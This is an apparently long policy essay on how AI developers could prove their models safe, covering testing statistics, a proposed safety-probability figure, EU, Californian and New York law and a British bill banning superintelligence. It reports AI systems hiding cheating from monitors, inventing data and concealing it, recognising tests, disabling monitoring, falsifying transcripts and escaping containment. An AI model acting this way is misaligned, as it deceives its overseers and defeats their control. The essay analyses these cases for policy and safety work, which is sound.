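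A developer that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can say, with 95% confidence, that its model fails less than once in 1,000 times. At a million uses a day, that bound still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. To support a bound of one in a million, which would allow about one failure a day, the developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to support the bound of 1 in 1,000.

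Even one catastrophe would be too many, whereas many products could tolerate a failure a day. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 100,000. If we assume for simplicity that any single use could cause the disaster, a model used a million times a day for a year would need a chance per use below about 3 in 100 trillion. Establishing this by testing alone would take around 110 trillion tests without a failure. At a million tests a second, that would take three and a half years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

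Aircraft engineers test a new airliner's parts, use well-understood physics to calculate how those parts fail, and design the aircraft so that no single failure brings it down. Neither they nor any other industry proves extreme safety by running the product for billions of hours before selling it. AI developers can also use several safeguards, but they don't have an equally reliable theory of how their models fail. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who said after the Challenger space shuttle disaster that surviving a fault on earlier flights didn't guarantee surviving it on the next one unless engineers completely understood the fault.

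The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If 3,000 tests consist of 300 variations on each of 10 situations, the developer may learn little more from them than from 10 tests. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic warns that single-question tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first, then grant it after the user rephrases it several times. Developers can correct these problems by writing longer and more varied tests, but it is much harder to correct for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

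### Models that recognize tests

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99 tests out of 100. Only 30 of the 3,000 clean tests then measure how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in those situations is 3/30, or about one failure in ten. If the model recognizes every test, the developer learns nothing about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, even by running more tests.

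Models were already good at telling tests from real use in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges. Models have become much more capable since then. OpenAI's proposal to block a training run over test recognition suggests that the company considers the problem serious enough to delay its own work.

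A model's belief that it is in a test can also make it behave worse, as the 2026 breaches showed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real computers after persuading itself that they were part of a simulation. A simulated attack may therefore exaggerate what a model would do to a target it knew to be real, while a polite answer in an obvious safety test may exaggerate how well it behaves. So a safety case needs evidence about what the model believed as well as what it did.

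The best source of such evidence so far is the reasoning that models write down as they work. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misbehavior in training and testing, covered in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. One model had left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. A reader would learn much more from a note like that than from the finished answer.

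Models do not always write their reasoning so plainly, and training can make it less informative. In an experiment published in 2025, OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing down its intention to cheat. The model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. This is why OpenAI's guidelines say the automated graders used in training should not see a model's reasoning. In another study that year, by Apollo and OpenAI, OpenAI's o3 model filled parts of its reasoning with words such as "watchers" and "disclaim", used in ways readers struggled to interpret. A future model might do most of its reasoning without words.

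OpenAI now measures what it calls monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A safety case that relies on readable reasoning should include such a measurement and lapse if the result gets worse. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to monitor less.

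### The Trinity calculation and Tegmark's proposal

Calculations can also serve as evidence. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Nobody could test this safely, so physicists had to calculate. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it would not happen, and in July 1945 the United States set off the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico.

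The reasoning is the same as for an ordinary fire, which goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it. In a 1946 report, written a year after the test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with what the hot gas would radiate away. Even with assumptions that favored ignition, they found that the gas would lose energy faster than the burning released it at every temperature. They admitted that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and they recommended further work.

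A more famous number comes from Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. The 1946 report contains no such probability. It argues instead that a runaway reaction was physically implausible.

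In May 2025, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute proposed that AI companies calculate a comparable figure, the probability of losing control, before they build superintelligence. He told the Guardian that it wasn't enough for companies to say they felt good about it. He calls this probability the "Compton constant" and estimated it at above 90%.

That estimate draws on a paper he wrote with three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They had AI models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to catch it, and measured how the results depended on the gap in ability. They then calculated how often a chain of overseers, each a little more capable than the last, could keep a much stronger system in check. One calculation was for a system 400 points stronger on the scale used to rate chess players, a gap at which the stronger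 player wins about ten games in eleven. The overseers would succeed 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three others.

These results are far less certain than the nitrogen calculation. The physicists knew roughly how nuclei collide and how hot gas radiates, and could choose assumptions that worked against their own conclusion. No equation connects how a company trains a model to the probability that the model will seize power. Tegmark's figure depends on whether success in a few games predicts success in the real world, and on how large a gap in ability one assumes.

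In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, largely because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. For extreme risks, the chance of such a mistake can matter more than the calculated number. If a company calculates a one-in-a-million risk, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is wrong and the real risk is 10%, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the company's figure.

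Tegmark's proposal would still be useful, because a company that publishes a number has to publish the assumptions behind it, and critics can then challenge them one at a time. His estimate is about 90,000 times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested for loss of control. A company that accepted their limit would have to explain which of his assumptions it rejects, and why. Regulators might mistake a precise-looking guess for a measurement, so they should reject any figure that comes without its assumptions.

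### Examining a system smarter than its examiners

Both kinds of evidence weaken when the system understands a test better than the people who designed it. Suppose an examiner considers it equally likely that a model is trustworthy or treacherous. If trustworthy models always pass a test and treacherous ones pass it a tenth of the time, a pass raises the odds in the model's favor to ten to one. If a treacherous model is clever enough to pass every time, the odds stay even. A superintelligence would by definition be very good at passing tests, so the examiner could learn almost nothing about its intentions from its results.

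Some computer scientists have gone further and argued that containment is impossible to prove. In a 2021 paper, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues started from a classic result in the theory of computation, that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop. They used it to show that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will harm people. The result is correct, but it is less of an obstacle to safety cases than it sounds, because a regulator only needs to judge the program under review. It could also refuse to license any program that its developer hasn't designed to be easy to check.

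The strongest reason for optimism is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A person who could never solve a hard Sudoku can confirm in a minute that a solution is right. A short program can check a mathematical proof far too long for any person to follow, no matter how clever or dishonest its author is. Wasil and colleagues suggest that people could verify arguments about AI systems the same way, without being able to understand them. A superintelligence might even write the proof of its own safety.

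Someone still has to state mathematically what the proof should prove. "This program never sends data outside this machine" can be stated this way, though the proof would depend on the hardware working as described. Nobody knows how to write "this system will never manipulate the people who use it" in a form a proof checker could handle. The most dangerous things a superintelligence could do are mostly hard to formalize in the same way, because they happen in people's heads or in the economy.

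Another possible answer is to advance in small steps, with each trusted system examining a slightly more capable successor. This may work for a while, but mistakes accumulate. If the developer needs ten judgments and each is 99% reliable, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time. The method also depends on the first system being trustworthy, and the misbehavior of 2026 suggests that developers don't yet have a suitable one. In September, OpenAI said that the industry had not "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

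Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that careful choices can make the risks of AI "very small", though never zero. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for what is coming. They disagree largely about whether the record on weaker systems predicts success on much stronger ones. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI to early aviation, which became safe only after decades of new regulation and advances in science and technology, and says there is little prospect that anyone can truly certify a model as safe. It adds that safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes, and that if critics are right about loss of control, AI is the first technology that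 people can't safely learn about by making mistakes.

On present knowledge, Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about a superintelligence that would act freely in the world, because no known test or proof covers that case. A developer could defend a much narrower claim. For example, it might run a very capable system on an isolated machine and let it output only mathematical proofs, which a short program would check before any person saw them. That would leave few ways to do harm, and the evidence would concern the machine and the checker more than the system's intentions. But such a product would earn companies much less than an agent that can run a business, and each added freedom would require evidence that they don't yet know how to produce.

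## Laws already in force in the European Union and American states

OpenAI's plan for safety cases is voluntary, but European Union law already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them. Most leading developers have also agreed to explain to a regulator in writing why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. However, the regulator doesn't have to agree before a model goes on sale. California and New York mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

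### Models that the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

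A developer whose model passes the threshold can argue that it is less capable than frontier models, or harmless for some other reason. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof on whether its model counts as dangerous.

The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, though developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

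The Act states the duties in broad terms. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to fulfill them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't prove it. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, but has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

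### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control broadly, and the possible causes it names include deception, self-replication, and AI that creates or improves other AI without human involvement.

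For each of the four risks, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the current model, so that the developer decides in advance which capabilities would concern it. For loss of control, the lowest tier might cover models that fail to switch off their monitoring in realistic simulations. The next tier might cover models that sometimes succeed, and the highest might cover models that succeed and then hide it. The developer also states which safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

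The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for flawed tests, safeguards that might fail and abilities that might grow after testing. If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that this cycle continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The developer may "only proceed" with development, sale or use if that condition is met. As written, this is the rule that advocates of mandatory proof want.

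But the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. The Code has no equivalent of the 1 in 100,000 limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested for loss of control, and it allows a developer to describe a risk in words such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore follow the Code and still reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. Since no one can yet measure the probability of losing control, a numerical limit might only have led developers to invent numbers. The Code does require the developer to justify its criteria, and the regulator can challenge that justification.

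### One model from training to market

Suppose that on January 4, 2027, an American developer settles on a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to release the model in Europe on June 1. It has signed the Code and does everything on the last permitted day. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would hear from it as follows:

| Date in 2027 | What the developer does |
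|---|---|
| January 18 | Notifies the Commission that the model will pass the threshold |
| February 15 | Approves its Framework, the document that sets out its risk tiers and safeguards |
| February 22 | Gives the AI Office the Framework without redactions |
| During training | Runs quick tests at points it chose in advance, such as each doubling of compute |
| April and May | Carries out the full risk assessment, with outside evaluators |
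| June 1 | Releases the model and gives the AI Office its Model Report |
| December 1 | Updates the report, if the model has changed and is still among its most capable |

In April, the model disables its monitoring in a simulation, which puts it in a higher tier. The developer has to make the risk acceptable before continuing. It might remove the model's access to some tools, add a second monitor that the model can't reach, and test again.

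The outside evaluators should normally have at least 20 business days and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer doesn't need them if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if the developer searches and finds nobody qualified. After release, the developer must give independent researchers free access to the model, and it normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days. By contrast, the assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted company control over confidential material.

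The Model Report is close to a safety case. The developer has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and say under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each test, so that the AI Office can see what the model did. The developer also describes how it will develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI. A regulator who read this part closely might get early warning of recursive self-improvement.

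The rules on when the report is due are much weaker than the rules on what it must contain. The AI Office receives the report on the day of release, so it has no time to study it before customers can use the model. If the office trusts the developer's good faith, it can accept a shorter version that day and wait three weeks for the rest. The shorter version gives the reasons for releasing the model but may omit the test results behind them. If the developer publishes the model's weights, any recall after those three weeks would be useless.

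If the model causes harm after release, the deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm. Samwald and colleagues allow two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have expired two weeks after the break-in began. A developer that monitors its agents badly can therefore report later, although the Code also requires it to look for incidents.

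### What the Commission can do

The AI Office can demand documents, and if these don't settle whether a developer is complying, it can test the model. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also lets the office test models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to demand information as the foundation of enforcement, because the office can't otherwise know what a model can do or how the developer trained it.

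The EU's rules on testing are unusually strong, giving the European Commission powers that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. Under its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, up to everything the company's own employees can see. It can also make the company turn off logging so that the company can't watch the tests.

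Finding independent testers may be harder. When the Commission judges whether an outside expert is independent, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement could count against organizations such as Apollo Research, which has the relevant experience partly because it works with OpenAI.

Article 93 lets the Commission request new safeguards if a test gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. If a developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding. Oddly, the clause on requesting steps to comply with the Act mentions the duties for all general-purpose models but not the extra duties for models with systemic risk. To enforce those extra duties, the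 Commission may have to rely on the clauses that depend on its own evidence of danger.

The Commission can fine a developer that it finds has intentionally or negligently refused a request, withheld access or broken the rules. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. That is a substantial fine, but a company that expected superintelligence to earn it trillions might accept it as a business expense.

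The company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the July 2026 regulation lets the Commission act faster by keeping a model off the market on a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the developer appears on first examination to have broken the Act.

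The Commission's emergency power is the closest EU law comes to refusing permission for lack of proof. If a developer's Model Report offered no serious evidence that people could control the model, the Commission could argue that the developer had failed in its duty to assess the risk, and block the release while it investigated. But it would have to show urgency and an apparent violation. If the Commission did nothing, the model would go on sale, whereas a new medicine needs approval first. The power might also face a challenge in court, because the Commission created it in a regulation that was supposed to set out only procedures.

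These powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. Much will depend on whether the AI Office has enough capable people. In a July 2025 statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting asked for 100 staff in the office's safety unit. They had assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, its staff may spend much of their time on models far behind the frontier.

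### Models that never go on sale

The Act applies to models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach that market. The Code does cover training a model that the developer intends to sell, as in the example above. But a company that built a superintelligence for its own research and never offered it to anyone would have a good argument that the law didn't apply.

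A system can escape before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's experimental model did in July 2026. The European Commission partly addresses this by counting a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others. A model that runs a chatbot's safety filters would probably qualify. It is much less clear whether a model that designs the next model would, although many researchers fear that use most.

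### Product safety instead of national security

The EU regulates AI to protect health, safety and fundamental rights within a single market. National security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaty, and the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If France built a superintelligence solely for its armed forces, the AI Office would have no authority over it. The Act would not cover a national project of the kind that Harris and Harris describe, even though it might be the most dangerous project of all.

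Regulating AI as a product also affects which threats developers must guard against. The Code requires them to protect their models against insiders and other expected attackers. The outside attacker it describes in detail is a team of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more, and theft by such a service is a central worry in *Superintelligence Strategy*. But the Code also counts the AI itself as a possible insider and requires barriers to stop it from copying itself to outside systems, a threat that many security rules written for human spies would not cover.

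The procedures are more open than those in national security cases. When the Commission accuses a developer, its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full, unredacted file under confidentiality rules. Both sides can therefore test the evidence, and a court can review any fine. The public sees much less, because companies need to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

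Developers must give the EU's AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except where national security laws that apply to them require otherwise. If the United States classified the evidence on how its companies control their most capable models, an American developer could redact the most important pages of its report. The Commission could still ask to test the model, but American law might forbid the company to cooperate.

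### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, including one in which a model evades its developer's control. Companies must also publish a report with each new model, including a summary of their risk assessments. They don't have to show that the risk is acceptable by any standard except their own.

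SB 53 goes further than European law in one respect, by requiring companies to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The requirement covers an unreleased model that works only on AI research.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have qualified on that ground. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents might have met that definition when they falsified transcripts. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company the size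 of OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration identifies frontier model developers to the state but does not require them to prove that their models are safe.

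Legislators have also turned to outside audits, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 laws on AI auditors. An auditor can catch a company that publishes a careful safety plan and then ignores it. Regulators who see only the company's own summaries would probably miss this. But unless the law also sets a limit on risk, a company with a weak plan can pass its audit by following that plan.

Stronger bills have come close to becoming law. In 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but the final version omits it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to obtain the state's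 approval before release, and Congress could still override both. Even under the abandoned bans, the attorney general would have had to prove in court that a risk was unreasonable, which would have been very hard for a kind of system nobody had built before.

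## The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

A British bill would make building superintelligence a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The European and American laws now in force let a company build it as long as the company follows their procedures. ControlAI drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament (MP), introduced it in the House of Commons on September 8, 2026.

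Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He described it as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and Browne likewise calls it a threat actor. If Sobel is right, nobody can prove that they will keep control, and a licensing authority would have to refuse every application or accept weak evidence. The bill therefore offers no licenses, so a developer can't earn permission by demonstrating control.

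ControlAI had a complete draft by May 2026 and published the bill the day before Sobel introduced it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The May draft sets out the offenses and powers in 42 sections. The version before Parliament, described by the law firm Pinsent Masons and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), has the same ban, limits on precursors and duty to seek a treaty.

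### A definition based on harm to the state

The May draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention human ability or training compute.

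An AI system that outperformed every mathematician but couldn't harm anyone would therefore stay legal, while a narrower system that could cut off the army's communications would not. The definition also stays useful as training gets more efficient, whereas a compute threshold has to be lowered.

But nobody can test for such an outcome directly, since a regulator can't let a model try to disable the government. Whether a model would succeed also depends on the state's defenses. A system that could paralyze the police this year might fail next year, after the police had repaired their software. A developer would need to know how good those defenses are, and much of that information is secret.

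The bill's wording is also broader than ControlAI's campaign suggests. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that no human can control. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, an earlier proposal by Sobel and ControlAI, covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape oversight and upend international stability.

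The bill's definition doesn't require autonomy, so it might cover a tool that only follows a criminal gang's instructions. In November 2026, a cyberattack that used AI tools led the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Nobody would call those tools superintelligent, and a court would probably not consider the damage to national security serious enough for the bill to apply, but courts would have to decide this case by case.

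### Resources, skills and research aims

Since officials can't measure the outcome, most of the draft's controls apply to precursors. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing and domestic security, would have to list three kinds of precursor in regulations.

A precursor resource is a measurable input to building superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list computing capacity designed for AI as a precursor resource and could add others. The draft doesn't set a number of chips or FLOP above which its rules apply.

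A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting closer to superintelligence as it improves. The draft names four:

- breaking into computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts;
- obtaining enough money to pay for infrastructure, services or staff;
- designing or acquiring weapons and other dangerous technology.

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently. It still counts as independent if human involvement is nominal, or if people only supply resources or carry out its instructions. An agent that could run an online shop and rent servers with the profits would probably have the financial skill, and AI companies would like to sell such agents.

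A precursor "accelerant" is a research aim that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list one, automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of designing models, producing training data or developing chips. Research falls under this definition only if the AI shapes its aims or methods and no person specifies or approves them before each important stage.

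Anthropic's practice in October 2026, with human researchers still in charge, might therefore be legal. But a researcher could get around the rule by approving every plan without reading it. The draft disregards nominal human involvement when it defines skills but has no such provision for automated research.

### What a developer can and can't use in its defense

The main offense is to develop a superintelligence, or help to develop one, intentionally or recklessly. Under section 7, helping includes activities designed to materially improve a listed skill or to pursue an accelerant. A company could therefore commit the intentional offense without aiming to build a superintelligence. Intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligence is also an offense.

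Under Section 7(3), a company charged with intentional development can't defend itself by showing that it meant to produce benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a side project of other research. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases are the kind of voluntary code this provision covers.

To prove recklessness, prosecutors would have to show a substantial risk that the activity could lead to superintelligence. They would also have to show that the developer gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would not have. Section 8(2) makes the substantial risk easier to prove by presuming it whenever the work has led to a material improvement in a listed skill. The draft doesn't make clear whether a defendant can rebut this presumption.

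A developer that ignored the government's required precautions would be considered reckless unless it produced evidence to the contrary. A court would also consider any extra precautions, but section 8(4) excludes those meant to manage the risks from a superintelligence instead of preventing its development. Removing hacking manuals from the training data would therefore count in a developer's favor, but not a sealed data center, constant monitoring or a shutdown switch. Most of the evidence in a typical safety case would be irrelevant to guilt. At most, it might help to reduce the sentence, because the judge must consider steps to limit the risk of developing or operating a superintelligence.

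The draft would require individuals who want to avoid liability for an offense to prove that they did not intend to contribute to it, could not reasonably have known that they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid doing so. This could be hard to prove for an engineer who worked on one part of a large model. British courts have sometimes softened rules that make defendants prove their innocence, and they might do so here, given the possible sentence.

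The draft's closest equivalent to a safety case is an assessment that the Home Secretary would have to publish before requiring precautions. It would explain how training might improve the listed skills, how each precaution would help, and why the precautions together are adequate without being excessive. The Home Secretary would have to review it at least every six months. The government would thus have to justify its rules, but it wouldn't have to prove that a particular model is uncontrollable.

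The ban also covers the armed forces and intelligence agencies, unlike the EU's AI Act, so it would rule out a British version of the national project that Harris and Harris describe.

Unlike the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, the British draft sets no conditions for lifting its prohibition. Even if researchers learned how to control a superintelligence, Parliament would have to change the law before anyone could legally build one. This prevents a regulator under commercial pressure from lifting the ban, but it also means that developers gain almost no legal benefit from improving control.

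### Registers, inspections and fines

The Home Secretary would designate important suppliers of AI computing as regulated providers. A designated cloud company, for example, would record who uses its computing capacity, how much they use and, as far as it knows, for what purpose. It would also send the government regular reports on its total capacity and largest users. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

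Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and require access to any AI system. They could test a model and forbid its developer to watch or keep a record of the test. This would stop the developer from training its next model to recognize the test or hide the relevant ability. But the Home Secretary could disclose only general conclusions that don't reveal how the test works. If prosecutors relied on the results in court, the defendant would struggle to check whether the test was sound. The draft doesn't explain how a court could reconcile that secrecy with a fair trial.

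The Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to stop an activity or the use of particular systems. To do so, the Home Secretary would have to reasonably believe that someone had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum length for a notice and gives no specific right of appeal, though a company could still ask the courts to review whether the decision was lawful. Preservation notices would require a company to keep evidence.

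The broadest power is the emergency direction, which doesn't require anyone to have broken the law. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity if a listed skill in one of its systems posed, or was close to posing, a material risk to national security. A direction could last up to six months. To renew it, the Home Secretary would have to review the evidence and give Parliament reasons. Disobeying any of these orders could lead to two years in prison.

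A person convicted of the main offense could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year, whichever is higher. If the offense continued, the court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine would be £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million a day, or £1 billion over a full year, if the offense continued.

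As a share of turnover, the maximum initial fine is more than three times the maximum under the EU's AI Act. Even if a company were willing to risk the fine, its executives might not be willing to risk life in prison. After a conviction, the court must also confiscate the relevant model weights, data, code and equipment, and order them destroyed unless investigators need them as evidence.

### Drafting errors in the May version

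Six provisions in the May draft contain faulty cross-references. Neither Pinsent Masons nor Mondaq mentions whether ControlAI corrected them before September.

| Provision | What it refers to | What it should probably refer to | Effect if read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6(3) | Itself | 6(2) | The definition of "material autonomy" doesn't apply to automated AI research |
| 6(5) | Itself | 6(4) | The Home Secretary could ban new research aims without a vote in Parliament |
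| 18 | 14(1), which doesn't exist | 14 | The penalty for pursuing a banned research aim is uncertain |
| 20(1) | 13(7), a duty on the Home Secretary | 13(9) | The fine for ignoring precautions isn't attached to that offense |
| 25(2) | 12(9), a power to make regulations, and 14(1) | 12(10) and 14 | Some grounds for inspections are uncertain |
| 34(3) | 36, for the meaning of "reporting period" | 35 | The deadline for reviewing emergency plans has no definition |

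A parliamentary committee could easily fix these errors, and courts can often read a provision as its drafters intended despite an obvious mistake. But courts are more cautious about doing this with criminal laws. A mistake in the rules on new research aims could matter a great deal, because pursuing a banned aim is meant to carry the same penalties as developing superintelligence.

The draft also defines a "material" improvement in a skill as one that an expert would consider meaningful, but only for the section on precautions. The offenses that carry life imprisonment use the word without defining it.

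The bill's offenses would take effect three months after it became law, but the Home Secretary would have six months to make the rules protecting people who report accidents. For up to three months, a researcher who discovered an unintended jump in a model's hacking ability might have no protection for reporting it.

### A lab with a better hacking model

Suppose a London lab trains a new model to write better software. In tests, its previous model could break into 5 of 50 simulated company networks without human help, and the new one can break into 20. Suppose also that the government has already listed the precursor skills and the required precautions.

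Finding software flaws is not a listed skill in itself. A model that only pointed out mistakes in code could not gain unauthorized access independently. But the lab's model also exploits the flaws, and an expert would probably consider a rise from 10% to 40% meaningful.

If the lab had deliberately trained the model to break into networks, prosecutors could charge the lab with intentionally helping to develop superintelligence. Section 7(3) excludes the defense that the lab did so to sell the model to banks that wanted to test their own security.

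If the lab wanted only a better programmer, the charge would have to be recklessness. The improvement would create a presumption of substantial risk, and prosecutors would then have to show that the lab had acted unreasonably. The lab might answer that it had removed descriptions of break-ins from the training data, checked that the training didn't reward them, and stopped as soon as tests revealed the improvement. If the model had broken into 12 networks in an early test and the lab had carried on, the court would have to consider the lab's failure to act on that warning. Keeping the model inside a sealed data center would not help to show that the lab had avoided building a superintelligence.

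The lab could receive an emergency direction to stop using the model even if it had taken every required precaution. The Home Secretary could issue one if the model's hacking ability was close to posing a material risk to national security.

Many developers of frontier models would have a similar problem, because models that improve at programming usually improve at hacking too. In the AI Security Institute's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra completed unrequested attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If Britain had passed the bill, a comparable improvement in a model trained there might well have triggered the presumption.

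ControlAI says it wants to ban only superintelligence. Miotti calls AI in general "vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness", and the draft requires precautions to be proportionate to the risk. But unless developers learn to improve models' programming ability without also improving their hacking ability, the bill could slow or stop the training of better general-purpose models long before anyone came close to superintelligence.

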